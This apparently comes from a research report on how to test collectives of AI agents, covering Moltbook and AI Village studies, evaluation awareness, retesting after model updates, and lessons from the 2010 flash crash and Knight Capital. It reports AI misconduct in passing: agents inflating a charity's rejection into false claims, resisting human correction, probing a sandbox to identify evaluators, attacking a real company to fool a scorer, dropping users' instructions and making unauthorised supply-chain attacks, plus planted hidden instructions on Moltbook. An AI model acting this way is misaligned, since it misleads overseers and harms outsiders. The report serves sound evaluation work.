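*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed 4.2 million posts from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook over eight months. As on human platforms, a few posts attracted a large share of the comments, and interest in a post faded at a similar rate to interest on Twitter. But upvotes grew more slowly than the number of comments, whereas on Reddit the two grow roughly in line. Almost 124,000 agents were active in the busiest week, soon after launch, and the number later fell by more than 90%, so a simulation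 based on the first fortnight would have modelled an unusual period.

Much of the activity may not show what agents do by themselves. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the fact that OpenClaw wakes an agent on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more. If a person tells the agent to post, the timing becomes irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

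Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which suggests they were running on their schedule. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human involvement, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral episodes, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

Irregular timing can have other causes, such as technical faults. Li's best supporting evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This shows that those accounts had attentive owners, but not that the owners dictated the posts.

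Safety tests need to cover human involvement. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got around Moltbook's checks to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for other agents to follow. A testbed with only well-meaning agents would leave out such misuse.

Two studies of Moltbook disagree on whether its agents influence one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents ignored feedback and did not adapt to those they interacted with. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of their communities. The question is hard to settle partly because nobody assigned agents to communities at random, so agents may resemble their neighbours because they influenced one another or because similar agents joined the same group. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale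 LLM Populations* (2026) reports that its Moltbook dataset does not record which model each agent runs on. A tester therefore cannot reproduce the mix of agents from that data.

In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) propose comparing results from simulation experiments with data from live platforms. As a testbed, they built a small news feed modelled on Moltbook, where they could change the number of likes that agents saw and the order of the posts. Agreement between the two sources would support the testbed's external validity, but disagreement would be harder to interpret because either source could be misleading, as the data from Moltbook may well be.

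The AI Village is smaller but easier to interpret, because its organisers know which model each agent uses. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account, describes a project that has grown to 27 agents, which work eight hours a day and can email people outside it. While promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, the agents received a polite rejection from the charity Heifer International. They recorded it as a sign of support and repeated that claim in later messages, until they were telling people that the charity was using the tool for more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. This failure required both an outside organisation and enough time for the agents to keep rewriting their notes.

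On another occasion, the agents spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When people told them so, some agents took the correction as an attempt to deceive them. A test without people could not have revealed this failure, which matters because many safety plans rely on human correction. But these cases show only that such failures can happen.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that recognises that it is being tested may behave differently than it would in deployment. This recognition, known as evaluation awareness, is hard to prevent.

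In April 2026, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* described an experiment in which staff put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from outside systems, and told it to find out where it was and why. The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and worked out an employee's full name from a username. It also found a list of more than 1,000 model names and used it to reconstruct a history of AISI's research. Staff tried to hide the clues after each round, but the agent found other ways to get the same information. It concluded from what it knew of AISI's work that it was in an evaluation. Removing more clues may not help, since an empty environment also looks like a test.

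That agent had instructions to investigate, so the experiment does not show how often an agent would notice a test during ordinary work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) study both whether four models can tell a test from deployment and whether they tend to do so.

Researchers get different measurements of unprompted suspicion depending on whether they examine a model's written reasoning or its internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's written reasoning mentioned a test mainly in extreme scenarios or ones designed to look like tests. Its internal activations suggested that it was considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic published those results in April 2026 and has since released newer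 models, whose rates may differ.

Few studies measure whether agents in a collective see their situation as artificial. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated workplace, is an exception. It uses other models to read each agent's reasoning and label any sign of this suspicion. In one example, an agent wonders whether two of its colleagues are AI agents. Simulated colleagues are a clue that a single-agent test does not contain. However, the labels are based only on written reasoning, so they would miss suspicion of the kind Anthropic found in Mythos Preview's activations.

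An agent's awareness that it is being tested could bias a result in either direction. The agent might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or it might steal from a neighbour in a simulated town because it thinks nobody will be hurt. A test can also cause real harm even when the agents know it is a test. OpenAI's ExploitGym agents expected a scorer to check their work, and they attacked a real company to learn how to fool the scorer.

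### When identical agents make the same choice

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices if they have the same instructions and history. Anthropic asked several groups of agents to write short stories on any subject, and agents in more than one group called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Another group was free to build anything impressive, and more than half of its agents chose either a program for drawing realistic images or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could have talked to one another and divided up the work.

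Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more than identical copies do, so a test with identical copies can overstate some risks and understate others. To see by how much, suppose each of 30 agents has a 20% chance of making a bad choice.

| Bad choices needed to cause a failure | Chance of failure if all agents choose alike | Chance of failure if they choose independently |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | 20% | 2.6% |
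| At least 1 | 20% | 99.9% |

The first row could describe a shared server that crashes when too many agents send it requests at once. Identical copies make a crash look almost eight times as likely as it would be with independent agents. The second row could describe a trick that spreads as soon as one agent discovers it, in which case identical copies make the collective look much safer than it is. Suspicion of being tested could spread the same way. If each of ten agents independently had a 29% chance of suspecting a test, at least one would suspect it in 97% of runs and could tell the others.

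Real agents will usually fall between these extremes. Anthropic still expects agents to act more alike than people would in the same situation, so a market crash or a confusing news story might lead many of them to make the same mistake at once. A tester can check how much this similarity matters by running the collective twice, first with fresh copies and then with agents that have different histories and models. If a failure appears only among the fresh copies, it is less likely in a varied population.

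### Making tests more realistic

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, lists five criteria for a testbed: it should support realistic numbers of varied agents, reproduce the behaviour of the most advanced ones, have external validity, be safe and give reproducible results. For external validity, researchers should be able to say under which deployment conditions their conclusions do and do not hold. This standard is reasonable because no testbed will be valid for everything.

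The criteria can conflict. The foundation suggests using smaller models trained to imitate advanced ones, which would make large populations affordable. But the smaller models would not be the deployed agents, and someone would have to show that they fail in the same ways. Live internet access makes a test more realistic, but the incidents of summer 2026 showed that tested agents can harm outsiders.

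*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding a few long tasks in real settings and studying the logs closely. In the paper's first trial, an agent built a simple app and got it into Apple's App Store, with one avoidable human intervention. It also made up a phone number for Apple's review process. Someone designing a simulated app store could easily have left out the step that led to this.

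These evaluations show what an agent can do, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the results are little help in estimating how often it will do it. The app trial cost about $1,000. At that price, the 300 failure-free runs needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% would cost about $300,000, and testing a large collective would cost more. Results also become harder to compare over time because the internet changes.

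Because every method has gaps, Reid and colleagues advise organisations in a 2025 report to look for agreement between several kinds of evidence, including simulations, observations from real use and deliberate attempts to cause failures. Two recent tests show why one simulation is not enough. In OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-6 Astra did far better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's simulations, it carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be right because the tests measure different behaviour. A company that saw only OpenAI's result might conclude that the newer model was safer in general.

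Reid and colleagues also recommend testing in stages, each exposing the organisation to a little more potential harm. For example, a retailer that wants agents to handle refunds could first test them in simulation, then give them real requests while staff make the decisions, and then let them approve small refunds for 1% of customers. At each stage, the retailer compares the results with what the previous stage predicted. Suppose the simulation predicted mistakes in 1% of cases, but the agents made 12 mistakes in the first 300 real requests. If the true rate were 1% and the cases were independent, 12 or more mistakes would occur less than once in 10,000 such trials, so the retailer should stop and find out why the simulation underestimated the error rate.

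This advice applies to organisations that control all their agents. A seller in a marketplace can limit its own agent's authority, but it cannot make its rivals introduce their agents gradually. Even if the early stages go well, some failures may appear only in large populations, so the retailer needs to keep checking as it adds agents and be able to reduce their number again.

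## How long does a test result stay valid?

A successful staged rollout gives a retailer evidence about one collective over a few weeks. Most deployed collectives are non-stationary populations, meaning that the agents or their behavior changes over time. These changes have four sources, some much easier to notice than others.

| Source of change | Example in an online marketplace | How a tester could notice |
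|---|---|---|
| Model updates | A seller's agent moves to a newer model | Version records, unless the provider changes the model silently |
| Entry and exit | A new seller arrives with its own agent | The list of participants |
| Memory and learning | An agent remembers a year of price wars | By examining its memory or its behaviour |
| Adaptation to rules or tests | Sellers learn which price patterns trigger an investigation | By the effects, which sellers may have reason to hide |

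### How soon the mix changes

Suppose the agents in a marketplace run on m models, and their owners replace each model at an average rate of λ per day, independently of the others. The chance that one model is still in use after t days is e^(−λt), so the chance that all m are still in use is e^(−mλt). The expected time until the first replacement is the area under that curve:

expected time until the mix changes = 1/(mλ)

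If each of eight models lasts 90 days on average, the mix changes after about 11 days on average, and the chance that it stays the same for 30 days is 7%. If a new participant also arrives every 30 days on average, the average time before the mix changes falls to about 8 days.

The formula assumes that replacements come at random times, but this matters little. If owners replaced each model exactly every 90 days, on unrelated schedules, the expected wait would be 10 days. The assumption that models are replaced independently of each other matters more. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* listed at least seven older models that would all shut down on 23 July 2026. If all eight models in the marketplace changed together every 90 days, the mix would last 90 days, and then none of the tested models would remain.

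The 90-day lifetime is only an illustration. In late 2025, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page listed Claude Sonnet 4.5 as available for at least a year after its release. If eight models each lasted a year on average, one would be replaced about every 46 days, although owners can switch to a newer model long before the old one shuts down.

The result may still hold after 11 days, because a new model may not change the collective's behaviour. If only a share c of replacements changes the outcome enough to matter, the expected time until the result is wrong is 1/(cmλ), or about 112 days when c is one in ten. Someone still needs to check the result after 11 days, because a tester can estimate c only by retesting after many replacements and counting how often the outcome changed.

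Eleven days is also short compared with the time the tests take. Each run of Keppo and colleagues' pricing market takes two to three days, so a tester would have to run 60 to 100 markets at once to finish 300 runs in eleven days.

### What a new model version can change

A result for one model version may not hold for the next. When Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three languages, most Opus 4.6 runs ended in a lockout or without a settlement, while almost all Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. The Opus 4.6 results would have greatly underestimated how often Mythos 5 agents reach a truce.

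The newer model also behaved in ways that a test for sabotage might miss. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. Anthropic classifies any settlement between the agents as a truce, whether or not the users would have accepted it.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, one measure improved while another declined. When swarms built a game together, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files, but few of their changes were accepted into the finished code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

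A new version of a model can be more or less cooperative than the previous one. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation fell with each new version of OpenAI's Mini models and rose with each new version of Google's Flash models.

| OpenAI model | Cooperation | Google model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
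| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

Affonso reports that cooperation by OpenAI's models fell to 1.5%, but that compares a Mini model with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so size matters as well as generation. Scores on coordination games varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85 across all 25 models. A tester with a limited budget would do better to recheck cooperation than coordination after an update.

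A model update can leave one test result unchanged and overturn another. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated an earlier test with newer models. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. In simulated populations of 12, successful types then replaced the others until one remained. When the three types started in equal numbers, the cooperative type won 53% of runs with both ChatGPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5.4 Mini. When most of the population started out aggressive, the aggressive type won 66% of runs with the older model and 22% with the newer one.

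Testers may not know that a model has been updated. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can change a model's weights, safety policies or supporting software without changing the address customers use to reach it. But evidence of a silent change is hard to interpret. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) studied an agent that adjusts its style of answering to please another model, GPT-4o. In May, habits learned on one kind of task strongly affected another kind in all eight runs. In June, with the same named version of GPT-4o, the effect was exactly zero in all eight. Liu attributes the difference to a silent update, but the effect reappeared in reruns on 27 June. The two earlier batches had reached GPT-4o through an intermediary, and a fault there could also explain the zeros.

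### Changes without an update

A few new agents can greatly change one outcome while barely affecting another. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), up to 10% of the agents in a discussion refused to change their minds. They did not win the others over, and the population's average opinion moved by at most 0.15. A tester who tracked only that average would have missed that the share of runs reaching agreement fell from 100% to zero for a Llama model and from 91% to 70% for a Qwen model.

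The mix of agents can also shift because owners copy one another. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users switched to whichever agent set-ups had earned their peers the most. In large groups, selfish set-ups took over in all three games tested, leaving the population worse off.

Releasing a new model can change the outcome even if nobody uses it. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) used records of 80,100 games to calculate how a regulator and two traders, Alice and Bob, would respond to a new model. In one example, Alice would have used the new model under the existing rules, cutting a fairness score from 1.00 to 0.976, so the regulator switched to rules that gave a score of 0.990. Neither trader used the new model under those rules, so a list of the models in use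 would have shown no change, but Alice's payoff rose from 0.49 to 0.52 and Bob's fell from 0.50 to 0.46.

After 43% to 53% of the simulated releases, the regulator's earlier rules were no longer the best available. Those rules may have been only slightly worse than the best ones, as in the example, so these percentages don't measure how often a release caused serious harm.

Memory can change behaviour while the weights and the mix stay fixed. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents play up to 500 rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma and varied how many past rounds they could see. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Agents running on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, cooperated 92% of the time when they could see two rounds and 21% when they could see 80. Cooperation largely recovered when the researchers replaced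 the real history with an invented cooperative one of the same length, so the decline came from what the agents remembered, not just how much. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above, but a ten-round test could not have distinguished these from the 18 in which it fell.

The decline may not be gradual. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent whose safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives a general figure, a median of 73 interactions before behaviour noticeably degrades. But this figure is a projection from a simulation framework and is no basis for a retesting schedule.

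Retesting each agent alone would miss some of these changes. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave agents firm opinions on a policy question. Without discussion, every agent kept its side for 20 rounds in all five models tested this way. When agents could talk to each other, groups running on GPT-4.1 stayed divided, but groups on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 abandoned their assigned positions.

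Future agents may also learn by changing their own weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that an operator can delete a harmful document from an agent's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights. In January 2026, the paper judged that leading models did not yet learn this way at scale.

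### When agents respond to the rules

Economists know this kind of failed prediction from the Lucas critique. In the early 1970s, governments used statistical models in which higher inflation went with higher output and lower unemployment to guide policy. The models implied that permanently higher inflation would keep output higher and unemployment lower permanently. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) explained why that policy would not have this effect.

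A firm that sees the price of its product rise cannot tell at once whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising, so it produces somewhat more. In simplified form:

output above trend = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If firms expect 2% inflation and get 5%, output rises. If the government then keeps inflation at 5%, firms come to expect 5%, and the gain disappears. Past data can show a reliable link between inflation and output, but the link fails when a government tries to exploit it. The Lucas critique is the general point that a link measured under one policy can fail under another because people change their decisions when the policy changes.

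Lucas accepted that the models predicted the next few quarters well, but he objected to using them to compare policies. By the same reasoning, a test of a marketplace may predict next week's prices under the current rules and still mislead about the effect of a new rule.

The critique applies to AI agents if they or their owners can learn of a new rule, change their behaviour in response and gain by doing so. Suppose a marketplace finds in tests that colluding agents post identical prices, and starts fining sellers whose prices match. Agents told to maximise profit could keep prices high but a few pence apart. A check for matching prices would then miss the collusion, although it had caught every case in the test data. A published test has the same weakness, since developers can train their models to pass it.

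The critique is much weaker for agents that never learn of the rule, or that cannot respond to it because of their instructions, weights and memory. Testers can also reduce the problem by running the collective under the new rule and giving the agents time to adjust. *ADAGE* (2025) builds such simulations, in which agents learn to respond to the rules while another part of the program changes them.

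Experiments with language model agents support part of this argument. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that changing only the trading rules changed prices, quantities and how buyers and sellers divided the gains. In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated workers' sensitivity to taxes shifted whenever tax rates did, so the best rate had to be recalculated. The trading experiment lasted only five periods, so it gives little idea of how agents adapt over months.

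Economists still disagree about how much the critique matters in practice. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) contrasts Rudebusch, who found that it had modest importance for monetary policy models, with Lindé, who argued that a standard test could not detect the problem in small samples. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites the argument that the critique is less of a concern for small policy changes because people take a long time to notice them. This argument is weaker for AI agents, which can read a new rule as soon as someone posts it.

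### Retesting, monitoring and expiry dates

A retesting trigger is an event after which a test result no longer counts until someone rechecks it. Under *Recursive Governance* (2026), a change of model version cancels an agent's old baseline and suspends the agent until it passes new tests. In the marketplace with eight models, that would mean a suspension about every 11 days. A two-level plan requires less testing, like a safety framework hosted by METR (2025) that sets trigger points for lighter and fuller evaluations. A tester could run a short check after every model change, and the full programme if the short check gives a different result or the rules change.

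Some triggers for retesting are announced in advance. Anthropic gave customers 70 days' notice before retiring two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is enough time to test a collective with the replacement model before switching.

The short check could be a regression suite, a fixed set of tests for failures that someone has already seen. For a collective, it might include an impossible task with a shared message board, a record containing an accepted cheat, and three agents with conflicting instructions. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding fresh cases that differ from the old ones, and measures the change between versions as:

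D = share of requests on which the two versions choose different types of outcome

The types might be answering, refusing or asking a human. A high D shows where to look but isn't itself a failure, since the new version may be better. D also doesn't detect changes in what an answer contains.

Randomness makes D harder to use with collectives. If a collective fails in 20% of runs both before and after an update, a run of the old version and a run of the new one will disagree 32% of the time by chance. The tester should first rerun the old version and compare its runs with each other. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) includes such reruns in its study of how to choose smaller test sets for coding agents.

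Records of real use can supply more tests. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving a new model the same tool results that the old one received and comparing the two models' conclusions. With a collective, this works only until the new model acts differently from the old one. The other agents would then have reacted differently too, so the tester has to run them live from that point.

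Between retests, operators can compare the deployed population with the range the tests covered. Suppose the tests used 10 to 50 agents, at most 80 rounds of memory and no messages between sellers. The operator could set alarms for a 51st agent, an 81st remembered round and any sign of a message. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly suggests that models that learn be retested automatically once they drift a set distance from their tested state. Such alarms would not detect changes in factors that nobody thought to list.

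An expiry date covers some of what alarms miss, because it forces a retest even if none has gone off. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wants evaluators to report how long their results should hold. Evaluators can use the earlier formula to choose a date. In the marketplace with eight models, if one replacement in ten matters, the chance of at least one important replacement reaches 10% after about 12 days. A company that controls all its agents and freezes their models can set a later date, based on how quickly memories grow and rules change.

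According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), keeping such claims current means constantly collecting evidence, verifying it and tracking versions, and the tools and standards for automating this work are still lacking. In a marketplace, someone also has to know when a seller changes its model. Rival sellers have little reason to tell one another, so the operator would have to make disclosure a condition of trading. Some financial rules similarly require firms to retest trading algorithms after major changes.

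## What did testing trading algorithms prevent and miss?

Marketplaces run by language model agents are new, but rival firms' automated agents have interacted in financial markets for decades. A trading algorithm is a program that decides at least one detail of an order, such as its price, size or timing. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. Each firm controls only its own algorithms, so these markets belong to the federated tier that Reid and colleagues describe.

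It is much easier to learn from public records what testing missed than what it prevented. A firm that finds a fault before launch has little reason to publish it, while a crash brings an official investigation.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). It starts with an investor who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

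The investor left the sale to an algorithm. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains, it sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The joint report gives this sequence:

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 pm | High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, start to sell what they have bought, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
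| 2:45:13–2:45:27 pm | These traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their combined holdings |
| 2:45:28 pm | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price starts to recover |
| 2:40–3:00 pm | Buyers vanish from many individual shares, some of which trade at one cent |

The algorithm sold more when trading volume rose, as if high volume meant that the market could absorb more. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next minute would be 1,800. If high-frequency traders then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, its target would rise to 3,600, even though there were no new buyers. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) reports that buy orders for E-minis fell to 1% of that morning's level.

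The trouble in individual shares had a different cause. Market makers are firms that offer to buy and sell at all times, and many of their systems paused, as designed, because prices had moved too far. The pauses protected each firm but together removed most of the buyers. Some sell orders then matched with placeholder bids of a cent, which nobody had expected to trade. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

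People have disagreed about the cause ever since. The Economist blamed "one big bad trade" in its headline, whereas CFTC commissioner Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", because the market was already nervous and short of buyers. The joint report did not name the seller, but the press identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, which said it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day (CNNMoney, *SEC CFTC flash crash*, 2010).

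Later evidence complicated this account of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) emphasised a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in separate markets in line. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. His contribution is hard to judge because he had switched his program off a few minutes before the steepest fall.

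Most of these accounts are compatible. The large sale probably started the fall, and other programs' ordinary reactions turned it into a crash. The size of the sale was not enough by itself to cause a crash. The joint report notes that the same investor had made a sale at least as large within the previous 12 months. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that accounted for price and time.

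A test of the selling algorithm alone would have confirmed that it sold 9% of trading volume, as intended. Running it on records of an earlier day would have added little, because recorded traders cannot react to new sales. The tester would have needed simulated traders who could. Even without a simulation, a cautious reviewer could have objected that the algorithm had no price limit.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

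Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, failed because of a fault in its own systems, not because of other firms' programs. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces that fault back nine years.

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers that sent orders to exchanges.
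2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. It did not retest Power Peg.
3. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to begin on 1 August. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
4. On 1 August, from 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
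5. After the market opened at 9:30 am, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept trading after it had filled customers' orders.
6. Staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven good servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. Other investors traded at distorted prices, because in 37 of the stocks Knight accounted for over half of all trading and the price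 moved by more than 10%.

Knight's failure came from an unplanned mix of old and new code across its servers. Testing the new code more thoroughly would not have helped, because it worked wherever Knight had installed it. Knight had introduced the code in stages, but this did not reveal the problem because the new kind of order did not arrive until the final day.

The SEC says that a second technician's check could have revealed the missed server, and that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Neither check would have taken much work or required a simulated market.

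Knight also had a warning ten months earlier. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after real trading resumed, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Repairs to agent collectives can be just as narrow. EAIR's repaired offices, for example, had new problems.

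### What the rules require firms to test

The SEC adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. The rule requires brokers to have automated controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them.

The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Stray trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. If the final positions of $6.65 billion built up at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about one second. Knight had never considered in its periodic reviews what would happen if its order router malfunctioned. The chief executive had certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

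EU rules cover testing in more detail. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, sets out the rules for firms and supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. The table separates tests of one algorithm from those that could reveal how it interacts with others.

| Requirement | What the firm has to do | Can other firms' algorithms react? |
|---|---|---|
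| Conformance test | Check that the algorithm exchanges orders and data correctly with the trading venue | No |
| Behaviour test | Check, in an environment separate from live trading, that the algorithm does nothing unintended and works in stressed markets | Only if the firm simulates them |
| Controlled deployment | Set limits in advance on products, orders, positions and venues | Yes, but mainly to small trades |
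| Annual stress test | Run twice the highest message and trade volumes of the past six months | No, other firms appear only as volume |
| Annual self-assessment | Review all algorithms and controls, and correct any deficiencies | No |

The stress test mainly checks capacity. If a firm's busiest day involved 10 million messages, its systems must be able to handle 20 million. But a market can fail while every computer in it is working, as in 2010, when high trading volume led the selling algorithm to sell too quickly.

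RTS 6 comes closest to a test of the collective when it requires that an algorithm "does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions". A firm cannot fully check this alone because it does not have its rivals' algorithms. A trading venue is better placed to check it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), or RTS 7, venues must offer ways to test for disorderly trading, but their members do not have to use them. A member need only declare that it has done such a test and say how, and the venue does not have to check the method or the result.

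Venues can meet this duty by offering test symbols, which are made-up products that members can trade for practice. Firms could use them to test their algorithms against one another, but only if they traded the same symbols at the same time.

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that most did the required conformance tests, and some did many more than the venue asked for. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they left the firm.

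Simulation testing varied more between firms. At some firms it was unsophisticated or seemed to cover too few market scenarios. Some firms invented stressful scenarios, some used data from past crises, and some did both. The better firms added each new crisis to their test data soon after it happened.

Past crises are useful for testing, but they have the weakness already seen in the 2010 case. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) compares replaying recorded market data with simulating many interacting agents. In a simple replay, an algorithm could sell a billion dollars' worth of shares without changing how the recorded buyers behave. Simulated buyers can respond by leaving the market, but the tester then has to show that they behave like real ones. The FCA does not report how many of the ten firms simulated traders that react, or how many faults the firms' simulations caught.

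ESMA reached similar conclusions from a review it ran with national regulators in 2024. Most firms had built order checks into their trading, but they applied and managed them differently, and the results were not always robust. ESMA also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. Its briefing, which is not binding, suggests considering a retest when a firm retrains a machine learning component, changes a data supplier or starts trading in a new market.

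### Simulated markets that crashed

Researchers have built simulated markets of interacting agents to study crashes. In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018), the agents are "zero-intelligence" traders, which follow simple random rules and do not learn or plan. One distressed fund has to sell, and the researchers set its holdings and selling behaviour to match the large seller of 2010. In the simulation, buy orders almost disappear and the price plunges, then recovers once the fund stops selling.

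Such simple agents reproduced a crash, so a tester might not need accurate copies of every rival's algorithm to find this kind of fragility. But the researchers already knew how much the 2010 investor had sold and how fast. The model also did not reproduce the long period of unstable prices after the real crash, because its traders could not respond to earlier events.

Testers commonly check that a market model produces "heavy tails", meaning that extreme price changes are more frequent than a bell curve would predict. This simulation produced them whether or not a flash crash occurred, so a tester could not use this check to judge whether the model could predict crashes.

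In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), a simulated market, crashes arise from trading between slow and fast agents. The researchers ran the simulation 50 times, with 1,200 trading sessions in each run. When fast traders cancelled more of their orders, crashes became more frequent but shorter. A rule against cancelling orders could therefore make crashes rarer but longer, which would be hard to discover by testing one trader.

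None of these models predicted the 2010 crash, because they were all built after it. They can be used to test explanations of the crash, and *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* cites a 2012 model by Paddrik and colleagues that was used this way. To predict the next crash, researchers would have to finalize a model and then say which conditions would cause a crash. Research on the causes continues. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026), for example, studies how borrowing can set off a crisis from inside the market.

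### Halts, price bands and kill switches

Regulators and exchanges do not rely on testing alone. They also use safeguards that act during trading, whatever the cause of the problem.

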